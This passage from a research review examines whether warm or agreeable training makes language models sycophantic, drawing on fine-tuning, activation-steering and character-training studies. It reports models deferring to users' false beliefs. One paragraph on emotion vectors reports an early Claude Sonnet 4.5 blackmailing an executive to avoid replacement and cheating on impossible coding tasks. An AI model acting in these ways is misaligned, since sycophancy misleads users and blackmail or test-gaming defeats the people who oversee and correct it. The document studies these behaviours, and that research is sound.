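The loss about doubled in Llama-8B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. It did not grow in Llama-70B or Mistral-Small, though the warm Mistral-Small got so many plain questions wrong that it had fewer right answers to lose. Averaged over all the models and contexts, warmth raised the error rate by 3.4 points more when the user stated a false belief than when they didn't. So warmth seems to increase deference, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

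The gap between the warm models and the originals was widest, at 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness with a line such as "Nothing seems to be going right". When the user was both sad and mistaken, the original Qwen-32B was 77% accurate and the warm version 49%. A café owner who mentions a terrible month before asking about the plan might therefore get a worse answer from a warm model than one who just asks.

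The team also tried simply telling models to be warm. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions then rose from 78% to 83%, but its loss from a false belief grew from 6.4 to 10.4 points. Qwen-32B's loss grew from 3.8 to 9.0 points. Llama-70B's result separates the two effects, because the model answered plain questions more accurately but still gave way to false beliefs more often.

### Was it the warmth?

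Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so for comparison Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions of Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to the originals in accuracy, and Llama-70B improved. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, with a statistically significant difference in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough by itself to cause the damage.

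Coldness did not reliably reduce deference, however. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that, on plain questions, the accuracy lost when a user stated a false belief fell from 3.8 to 2.5 points in the cold Qwen-32B but rose from 6.5 to 7.7 in the cold Llama-70B. The cold Llama-70B was blunter than the original and answered more questions correctly, but it still gave up about as many correct answers when the user was mistaken.

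The cold replies were also shorter and more direct than the original ones, which may have helped on factual questions. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore added a neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before, and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either warm replies or, as the control, the original replies.

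Training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with both. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 49% to 35% with the unchanged replies, but only to 44% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops mostly to a mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

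This is a serious challenge to the claim that warmth makes models less accurate, at least for small models. It is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the three models gave the non-sycophantic answer on Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test only 3.7% to 6.4% of the time before any of this training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that warmth does matter. The team built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, and made two versions of the replies. One was warm throughout. The other varied the tone with the task, and was firm, for instance, where a user might be fishing for agreement. They then checked whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These are the honesty scores:

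| Model | Before | Warm throughout | Varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Warm training lowered honesty in all three models, and varying the tone prevented some or all of that loss. But GPT-4o wrote the two sets of replies separately, so the firm ones may have contradicted users more often as well as sounding different. The effect of emotion is also unclear, since emotional messages raised scores on this honesty test by 5 to 24 points, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness made warm models err more.

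Settling the dispute would require fine-tuning the larger models on the unchanged replies and measuring how much accuracy they lose when a user states a false belief. Until then, the best evidence that warmth itself increases deference comes from telling models to be warm, because that involved no fine-tuning.

### What happened to safety refusals

Warmth training barely changed the refusal rates in the table above, just as changing a model's sycophancy directly had no consistent effect on its refusals. The largest change was a 1.9-point fall in Llama-70B, which is within the margin of error. Three of the five models became more deferential to mistaken users but refused harmful requests about as often as before.

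One reason may be the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals as one of six equally common types of conversation, so that training would not stop the models from refusing. The warm models were therefore trained to refuse in a friendly tone, but had much less training in telling users that a belief was wrong.

The harmful requests came from AdvBench and were fairly blatant. The warm models did become more harmful in subtler ways, as they were more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give incorrect medical advice. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many believe he escaped, and described the possible routes.

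Some models also became less cautious. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the original Llama-70B declined 633 medical questions, the cold version 710 and the warm version only 50. Refusals fell similarly in Llama-8B, but not in the other three models. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some that the warm models worded more gently.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth fine-tuning also made models more susceptible to jailbreaks and more likely to produce harmful output. To counter this, they rewrote the user's side of the training conversations to make the user disagreeable, and paired it with warm replies that calmed the situation. Across four models, this reduced the harm compared with ordinary warmth training, and the models stayed warm.

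Training a model on conversations with difficult users favours the persona of a patient nurse over that of a clerk who never contradicts anyone, because the conversations show someone being kind without giving in. Cheung and Yang examined the models' internal activity and found some evidence that this training made the directions for warmth and compliance less alike.

These results count against the idea that accommodating models are safer. They do not test the original hypothesis that training a model to be harmless makes it more accommodating.

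### Agreeableness, warmth or engagement?

Another Big Five trait, conscientiousness, may matter as well. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave Big Five personas to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. In their sycophancy test, the model answered a multiple-choice question and the user then rejected the answer. They highlight that low conscientiousness led to worse scores on this and several other safety tests, though the effects varied between models. The low-conscientiousness persona's description began with "extremely unsure" and ended with "extremely careless". Someone who is unsure of an answer may drop it when challenged, even if they don't care about pleasing anyone.

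Agreeableness is one of several traits that can make a model defer to users. It predicts agreement with users' opinions in most of the small open models that Shah and colleagues tested, but not in GPT-OSS 20B. On factual questions, the evidence is stronger for warmth, which increased deference in GPT-4o and some open models. The evidence for engagement is a handful of answers from Nova Lite. No persona had a visible effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although a test of 20 questions could easily have missed one.

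None of this shows that a warm character has to be deferential. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Character training based on a written description of a loving character might also have a different effect.

All these experiments mainly measure agreement, which is only one part of flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreeing with a false claim and praising the user as separate behaviours. A warm assistant might call the café owner's plan wonderful and then mention the rent, or it might give no praise and not mention the rent either. A test that only counts endorsements of false claims would miss the flattery in the first reply.

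## What steering a model from the inside shows

Prompts and fine-tuning change many things about a model at once, so it is hard to tell which change made it agree more. Steering is a more direct test because researchers can add a single vector and check what changes besides the trait they targeted. Pushing the model away from sycophancy should also make it harsher if sycophancy and kindness share an internal direction, and more dangerous if candour and malice share one.

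### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track emotions such as happiness or fear. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted these vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activity varied most in neutral transcripts, since those had little to do with emotion.

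The vectors differed mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is), then in arousal (how intense it is). The team stresses that none of this implies the model feels anything.

Steering with these vectors changed how often Claude was sycophantic. *The Geometry of Yes*, a follow-up on open models, reports that the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "calm" were associated with more sycophancy in Claude, and that suppressing them made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. So in Claude, some of what makes a reply kind also seems to make it agree with the user.

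The "calm" vector also reduced some serious misbehaviour. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant, and 22% of the time it blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that steering towards "calm" lowered this rate and made the model cheat less on impossible programming tasks. One vector therefore made Claude both safer and more sycophantic, as the hypothesis would predict. But the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and cheating, so "calm" may have worked by countering desperation, which has little to do with being nice.

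A harsh reply is also not necessarily a harmful one. The harsh, candid reply about the café insults the user but may keep them from losing money. If suppressing "loving" only makes Claude ruder, the trade-off is between avoiding flattery and being polite. There would be a trade-off with harmlessness only if the harsher model encouraged or carried out more harm.

Two other findings about Claude fit the hypothesis less well. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. One user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Another had ignored chest pains for weeks. All eight times, activity along the "loving" vector rose just before the reply. Yet Claude told the first user, "I'm concerned about this decision", and told the second that it needed to be direct. The sample is small,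 but it shows that the "loving" vector can be active while the model is candid.

The other finding is that post-training made the emotions "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Sonnet 4.5, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. If developers had made the model a flatterer by training it to be cheerful, "enthusiastic" should have become more active.

It is also unclear how much an emotion vector represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) sorted stories by emotion using only an average of fixed vectors for the words in each story. This method picked the right one of 12 emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess. Steering did change Claude's behaviour, so the steering results still hold. But the "loving" vector may partly represent affectionate vocabulary, and a model that writes affectionate words may be less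 likely to follow them with a correction.

### The same test in two open models

*The Geometry of Yes* repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, using 100 prompts in which a user put forward something doubtful, such as a delusion, a pseudoscientific claim or a bad business idea. A judge model labelled each reply's stance and, separately, its tone. A "harsh" tone meant cold, dismissive or condescending.

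Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards the average of "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models warmer and more sycophantic. When the team steered Qwen strongly the other way, its sycophancy fell sharply and its harshness rose, as in Claude. Gemma did not become harsh at any strength tested, but the team steered it only up to 0.2, compared with 0.5 for Qwen, because it was unstable beyond that. Stronger steering might have made Gemma harsh too.

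They then asked what it was about pleasant emotions that made the models agree. Their guess was a wish for approval, so they built a second vector c from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. It pointed in much the same direction as the pleasant emotions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. To separate the two, they removed the shared part. With p as the pleasant-emotion vector, scaled to length 1, what remains is:

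c_rest = c − (c · p) p

Steering with the full vector c raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. The remainder, c_rest, which leaves out pleasant emotion, did not raise it at all. Sycophancy still rose when the models were steered with pleasant emotion after the approval-seeking part had been subtracted. In these models, the push towards agreement therefore came from the pleasant emotions rather than from anything specific to seeking approval, which fits warmth-driven accommodation better than ingratiation.

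The team also reports that steering with c_rest lowered sycophancy while the replies stayed warm, which would make it a way to get candour without harshness. In Qwen, though, the rate fell only from about 20% without steering to about 18%. That is far below 80%, but a two-point drop on 100 prompts is too small to count as a remedy.

### One axis for refusing and agreeing

These experiments measured tone. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked at harmlessness more directly by measuring how steering Llama 3.1 8B along two axes, valence and arousal, affected both sycophancy and refusals. They built emotion vectors from a large collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions, found the two directions that best matched ratings of valence and arousal, and steered the model along each in turn.

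Arousal had the more consistent effects. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it agreed with the user on political questions.

| | Lower arousal (−0.30) | No steering | Higher arousal (+0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| Agreed with the user's politics | 61% | 78% | 84% |

Refusal and sycophancy share a direction, but steering along it to make the model refuse harmful requests more often also made it agree less with the user. The hypothesis predicts that a safer model will agree more. One explanation is that the direction partly reflects a readiness to say yes, whether the user wants help with something harmful or support for an opinion.

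The effect was much smaller on philosophical questions, where agreement ranged from 65% to 71%. Steering along random directions changed little. The effect on refusals also appeared in two Qwen models, though it took about seven times as much steering.

A model can refuse more requests without being safer, because some of the requests it refuses may be harmless. At the strongest setting, lowering arousal raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 86% on one test. Steering that strong also garbled 29–71% of the output, so the exact refusal rates are unreliable. At strengths up to 0.20, less than 2% of replies on the refusal tests were garbled.

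The valence results were less consistent. Steering towards unpleasant emotion cut agreement on political questions from 78% to 47%, which matches the finding in Claude. But on questions about language research, steering in either direction reduced agreement. Calm also seems to work differently in the two studies. Steering towards "calm" raised sycophancy in Claude, but lowering arousal reduced it in Llama. Calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and its pleasantness may matter more.

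Sun and colleagues think that much of steering's effect on refusals comes from changing how likely particular words are. "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies, and words typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal corner of the plane. When the team froze the scores of 21 such words after the first step of generation, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, even without steering. Freezing 21 random words had no effect. So a vector can make a model refuse more by making a few opening words more likely, without making its character more cautious.

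### Joy and anger

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered the same Llama model towards particular emotions and ran a wide set of safety tests with their benchmark, PsySET. When steered towards joy, the model refused fewer restricted requests, resisted jailbreaks less well and corrected false statements in users' questions less often. The safety problem also appeared when they told the model to be joyful, so it was not caused by the vector itself.

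Steering the model toward joy, like steering it toward arousal, made it both less harmless and less willing to contradict people. If a developer's training made a model joyful in this sense, the developer would get both problems.

Steering the model towards anger also made it correct fewer false statements and use more toxic language. Its replies were ruder but no more candid, like the harsh and false reply about the café. It did protect private information slightly better, perhaps because its replies were shorter and it refused more often.

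Banayeeanzade and colleagues also steered personality traits. Raising agreeableness made the model agree more with stereotypes, another case of harm and agreement rising together. The models were already very agreeable, so steering could raise the trait only a little further.

### Skeptics, judges and devil's advocates

Steering emotions is an indirect way to change how readily a model agrees. A developer who wants more disagreement could steer towards a character whose job is to disagree. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried this with vectors from the library of 275 roles produced by the Assistant Axis work. These vectors weren't designed to target sycophancy. For comparison, the researchers made one that was, using about 2,000 questions that each had one sycophantic and one honest answer.

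They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states a view and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that view. The main measure was:

sycophancy = log probability of the matching answer − log probability of the other answer

The table shows how much steering changed this measure and, in percentage points, the share of matching answers. Without steering, Gemma matched the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

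| Vector | Gemma, log odds | Gemma, answers | Qwen, log odds | Qwen, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in log odds on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. If one counts answers instead, the ranking of the models reverses, with the roles doing slightly better than the purpose-built vector on Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) and much worse on Qwen (13.0 against 20.9).

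None of the three roles is antisocial. A judge, for example, can rule against someone without wishing them harm. The experiment therefore supports the view that models can play characters who disagree without malice, like the stern nurse.

The Qwen results need caution because Qwen became less sycophantic when the team steered it in almost any direction. Random vectors lowered its log odds of sycophancy by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that those of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. The same problem affects the purpose-built vector. On Gemma, where random vectors had little effect, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. The audit of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues had no random vectors for comparison, so some of the changes it attributes to particular traits could also be a general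 response to being steered in any direction.

Role names don't reliably predict what a vector will do. Steering towards "Scientist" and "Contrarian" reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them reduced it. It is hard to see why making a model less contrarian would make it agree less, unless being steered at all matters more than the direction of steering.

Steering toward accommodating roles did not reliably increase sycophancy. On Gemma, the vectors for "Peacekeeper", "Pacifist" and "Collaborator" raised the log odds by only 0.03 on average. If accommodating characters were the source of flattery, these three should have made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Qwen was not a fair test, because its sycophancy rate was already 84%, which left little room for an increase.

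A model that disagrees with everything would also score well on this benchmark, so Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. When the model steered towards Skeptic was told that water is a chemical element, it respectfully disagreed and explained that water is a compound. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three of the 16 replies were too unclear to mark.

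This is reassuring, but the unsteered model also got all 16 right, so the test could show damage but not improvement. The AI reviewer that marked the answers knew which vector was in use, and many of the saved replies stopped at 500 characters. More importantly for the hypothesis, the team didn't test harmlessness. The role vectors show that researchers can reduce agreement without any data on sycophancy, but we don't yet know whether the model then becomes more willing to help with something dangerous.

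### Antisocial features that come apart

Dark Triad steering approaches the question by changing how antisocial a model is. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a small number of "features" from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and ideally its own meaning, so researchers can strengthen one without changing the others.

Berg and Lulla looked for features that were much more active when Llama 3.3 70B answered as a manipulative person than when it answered as a kind one. They strengthened the top three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". The model's average score on 12 everyday scenarios, rated from 1 to 5 (most antisocial), rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its callousness score on an empathy questionnaire rose from 1.77 to 3.73.

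Steering each feature alone had a different effect. The manipulation feature made the model more exploitative but no more aggressive or callous. The "without consequences" feature raised aggression and callousness. The feature for disregarding expectations mostly strengthened the model's support for harmful choices it already endorsed. If malice has several parts, there is less reason to expect bluntness to be linked to all of them.

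The finding that deception did not change rests on two tests, and the second is stronger evidence. The first was a game in which the model could mislead a partner about a payoff. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even when the researchers told it to be Machiavellian, so the game may be unable to detect a change. The second test used two of the 12 scenarios, and the steered model kept the most honest score, 1, on both. These scenarios can detect a change, because the Machiavellian prompt produced an average of 4.83 over all 12, which would have been impossible if those two scores had stayed at 1.

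In one scenario that comes close to testing candour, the model's character benefited from someone's misunderstanding. Steering the model to be more antisocial made it more willing to let the misunderstanding stand, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.6. This is a single scenario with five trials, but the result goes against the idea that antisocial characters are more candid.

Berg and Lulla also weakened the three features, which is closer to what developers do when they train out antisocial behaviour. The scenario score hardly moved because it was already near the bottom of the scale. But narcissism rose, and the model endorsed harm in 40% of moral dilemmas where the harm achieved little, up from 20%. Weakening antisocial features is evidently not the same as strengthening good ones. The model answered these tests with single digits, so they don't measure its tone or whether it had begun to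 flatter.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, found a feature for agreeableness in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by comparing pairs of sentences that differed only in how agreeably someone behaved. Strengthening it improved the model's performance on tests of anger management and ethical competence, and slightly worsened it on tasks that call for self-agency. People show a similar pattern. The result supports the assumption that agreeable and prosocial behaviour go together in a model, though with some loss of independence. But the tests measure social skill, and a model could do well on them and still tell the café owner to go for it.

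### What a right angle does not prove

The role vectors are nearly at right angles to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with every cosine similarity between them below 0.17 in absolute value. This does not show that the two kinds of vector act independently, or that a developer could use one without any of the side effects of the other.

Suppose a model's activity consisted of just two numbers, x and y, and its tendency to agree were x + y. Subtracting 1 from x and subtracting 1 from y are changes at right angles, with a cosine of 0, but each lowers agreement by 1. The angle between two vectors compares them only at the point where they enter the network, and their effects depend on how later layers use them.

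The angle between two steering directions doesn't reliably predict whether they have similar effects. Sun and colleagues found that the standard refusal vector lies at 86.5° to the plane of valence and arousal, yet both control refusals. The refusal vector also affects sycophancy, which fell from 77.6% to 57.0% when they added the vector and to 66.4% when they subtracted it. In Gemma, "Judge" is closer to "Peacekeeper" (a cosine of 0.65) than to "Skeptic", but "Judge" reduces sycophancy and "Peacekeeper" barely does.

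*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing one direction from a model's activity can weaken another in later layers, even when the two start out at right angles. Forcing overlapping vectors apart may also remove what makes them work. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for the Big Five traits overlapped, agreeableness with openness for instance, and making them all perpendicular made steering much weaker.

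A better test would measure how each behaviour responds to a push. For a small push of strength α along a vector v:

change in sycophancy ≈ α (s · v)

change in harmfulness ≈ α (k · v)

Here s is the direction in which sycophancy rises fastest, and k is the direction in which harmfulness rises fastest. If s and k point in exactly opposite directions, any steering that lowers sycophancy raises harmfulness. Otherwise, some steering lowers sycophancy without raising harmfulness.

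That push may have to be strong. If s and k have a cosine of −0.9, a push that leaves harmfulness unchanged must be about 2.3 times as strong as the most direct push to reduce sycophancy by the same amount. Since strong steering garbles a model's output, two behaviours that are separable in principle could still be hard to separate in practice. Llama's response to arousal suggests that it doesn't have this problem, because along that axis sycophancy falls as refusals of harmful requests rise.

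### Why steering is cruder than training

A steering vector changes the model's activations in the same way whatever the user has said. The café owner needs a model that objects to the sums and agrees that the street is busy, if it is. A "Skeptic" vector adds the same amount of scepticism to both, so whether the model objects only where it should depends on the rest of the network. Training can use examples of both kinds, rewarding agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong.

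Steering also reduces the quality of the writing more than prompting or supervised fine-tuning does. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several ways of getting Llama to express an emotion. The strongest vectors, added at every layer, produced the right emotion in 92% of open-ended replies, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. Adding vectors at only two middle layers succeeded 75% of the time, with a fluency of 4.3. Supervised fine-tuning on examples succeeded about as often (74%) and kept fluency at 4.8. The best prompts succeeded 87% of the time, with a fluency of 4.6. DPO, another training method, succeeded only 58% of the time.

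A vector can also be easy to override. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a plain description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode a vector pushing the other way. Some vectors change only how a model describes itself. When Berg and Lulla steered with features chosen by their labels, including "narcissistic", the model rated itself as darker on a questionnaire but made the same choices in the scenarios as before.

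A side effect of steering may not be a side effect of training. Claude may become harsher when researchers suppress "loving" because they suppress it everywhere, including in replies that would have been both warm and candid. Training may also have side effects that steering does not. Even if a vector can reduce sycophancy without doing harm, harmlessness training might still push the model along another direction that raises sycophancy.

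## Character training: can a model be taught to be both candid and kind?

In character training, developers describe the character they want and fine-tune a model towards it. They can specify that the character should comfort people who are upset and also tell them when their sums are wrong. It is less clear whether a model trained on such a description ends up with both qualities, and what else the training changes.

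### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have, and treats avoiding flattery as part of caring about the user. A passage on wellbeing lists flattery with manipulation and encouraging isolation, and names honesty among the things that reflect "real care". Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good.

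Anthropic also limits how far candour should go. It calls moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should therefore tell the café owner about the rent, then accept that resigning on Friday is the owner's choice. In doing so, it would act like the patient nurse rather than the clerk who never contradicts anyone.

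However, the document describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on Claude's character. OpenAI trains its models towards a similar document, the Model Spec. Neither company has published its full method, so the detailed evidence comes from much smaller open models.

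### Three characters on paper

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of character training. They wrote 11 constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements, for characters including a poet, a joker and a saboteur. Three of the characters bear directly on flattery. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths, stays ethical and puts the good of humanity first. The "loving" assistant is gentle, validates feelings and offers hope. The "sycophantic" assistant always agrees, praises lavishly and excuses mistakes.

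*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026), a paper by anonymous researchers, reprints the constitutions as instructions for a judge, and calls the flourishing one "goodness". The full lists show where the three characters differ:

| | Flourishing | Loving | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome truths | Tells them directly, even when they are hard to hear | Avoids harshness and judgement, offers reassurance | Overlooks mistakes or excuses them |
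| Disagreement | Disagrees clearly with unethical or mistaken views | Guides the user towards acceptance and harmony | Quickly adopts the user's view |
| Attitude to the user | Assumes good intentions | Affirms the user's worth | Admires the user's brilliance |

The loving and sycophantic characters both validate the user's feelings, but only the sycophantic one has to defer to the user. The loving constitution doesn't mention honesty or correcting mistakes. A loving assistant would fit its description whether it gently told the café owner about the rent or only offered comfort, but the flourishing assistant would have to mention the rent.

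### From a list of statements to a character

Maiya and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, three small assistants that had already been through ordinary post-training. After writing the constitutions, they trained each model in two steps.

The first step is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered a large set of prompts after receiving the constitution and instructions to embody it. Some prompts came from a general collection, and others were written to bring out particular lines of the constitution. The student answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO then trained the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own.

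The negative examples came from the student's default Assistant persona, not from an antisocial character. If the student had told the café owner to go for it and the flourishing teacher had mentioned the rent, training on the pair would have directly rewarded candour. If both had mentioned it, the student would have learned little except tone.

The second step is introspection. The student, now partly in character, responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, one of which asked for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts then reinforced the character and filled in details that the constitution had left out. The nonchalant version of Llama, for instance, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

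Both steps changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can add to or remove from a model. The team released the adapters for all 11 characters.

The trained characters were harder to dislodge than prompted ones. The team told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the character from the reply. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while trained models mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score (out of 1) was 0.66 to 0.84 after distillation alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 after both distillation and introspection. A judge model also rated the trained models more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

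But lasting changes are only useful if they are the right ones, and Maiya and colleagues write that their training changes manner more than content. When they asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one short sentence, the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. None of them answered the question. That is reassuring about harmlessness, but training that mostly changes manner could also produce a model that sounds frank and still leaves out important information.

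### Which traits the models choose

Questionnaires are a poor way to measure a model's character, because a model's description of itself often doesn't match its behaviour. Maiya and colleagues instead gave the model two words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever trait it preferred without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user prompt, and a judge model inferred from the answer which trait it had picked. The team used 25,000 such answers to give each of about 150 traits an Elo score, the rating used in chess, where a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent.

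Both the flourishing and the loving constitutions made Llama less likely to choose unpleasant traits such as arrogance. The flourishing model favoured ethical traits more and sycophancy less, while the loving one was more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned model, by contrast, became more argumentative and less remorseful.

The misaligned model's preference for argument is consistent with antisocial characters being blunt. But the flourishing constitution reduced the preference for both arrogance and sycophancy, which is evidence against the idea that developers must accept more of one to get less of the other.

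It is still only a choice between labels, so a model could avoid the word "sycophantic" and tell the café owner to go for it anyway. GLM 4.5 Air was also both teacher and judge, so the judge may simply have detected its own version of each trait. The team acknowledges a risk of circularity and recommends human raters.

The same test shows how strongly a constitution can shape a model's character. Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training also strengthened each model's preferences for and against particular traits. At least among small models, then, the starting model need not determine the final character, although some of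 the agreement may come from using the same teacher model for all three.

### Candid characters and true answers

If the flourishing assistant is more committed to the truth, it might be expected to do better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These are the percentages of correct answers, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points:

| | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
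|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

The flourishing constitution made almost no difference to Gemma's score, and lowered Llama's by 3 points and Qwen's by nearly 7. The loving model scored higher than the flourishing one in two of the three cases. Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character noticeably reduced capability, but Qwen's losses here are well outside the margin of error.

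Qwen lost about as much with the loving constitution as with the flourishing one, so the loss probably comes from something the two kinds of training share. The same seemed true in Shi and colleagues' comparison of warm and unchanged replies. The misaligned model's low score is less surprising, because its constitution instructs it to give plausible but misleading advice.

TruthfulQA is also a weak test of candour, because the model chooses among written answers with no user hoping for a particular one. A flatterer could score well by knowing the right answers, even if it would withhold them from a user who disagreed, and a candid model could score badly because it believed common misconceptions. A better test would be to state false beliefs to the flourishing, loving and original models, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with warm models, and count how often each one agreed.

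### Models as judges of character

*Side Effects of Character Training* looked more broadly at how training a model on one constitution affects its scores on others. The researchers compared Qwen 2.5 7B with 11 character-trained versions of it, and scored every version on all 11 constitutions using a method from *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025).

EigenBench has models judge one another. Two models answer the same prompt without knowing what the judge will look for. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer and then chooses the one that fits better, or declares a tie. It does this with the answers in both orders, and if its choice flips, the result counts as a tie. From many such comparisons, a statistical model estimates a number T for each pair of models. T_ij is roughly the chance that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. The final scores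 t satisfy:

t_j = sum over all judges i of t_i · T_ij

A model's score therefore depends on how highly the judges rate its answers, and judges with higher scores count for more. Suppose there are only two models, A and B. A picks its own answer 80% of the time, and B picks A's answer 60% of the time. A simple average would give A a score of 0.70. The formula gives A 0.75 because A has the higher score, so its choices count for more.

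With N models, the score then becomes a rating:

rating = 1500 + 400 · log₁₀(N · t)

A gain of 400 points means t is ten times as large, and a gain of 120 points means it has roughly doubled.

Giving more weight to the judgements of better-rated models makes sense if models that have a quality are also better at recognising it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness, but that plainspoken models may not be better judges of plainspokenness, which matters for any attempt to measure candour this way. Still, the method seems to work reasonably well in general. Its judgements were close to those of human raters, and it could rank models on difficult science questions without the right answers.

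### The sarcastic model that looked misaligned

*Side Effects of Character Training* confirms that character training mostly does what developers intend. A model gained an average of 156 points over the original Qwen on the constitution it was trained on. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy.

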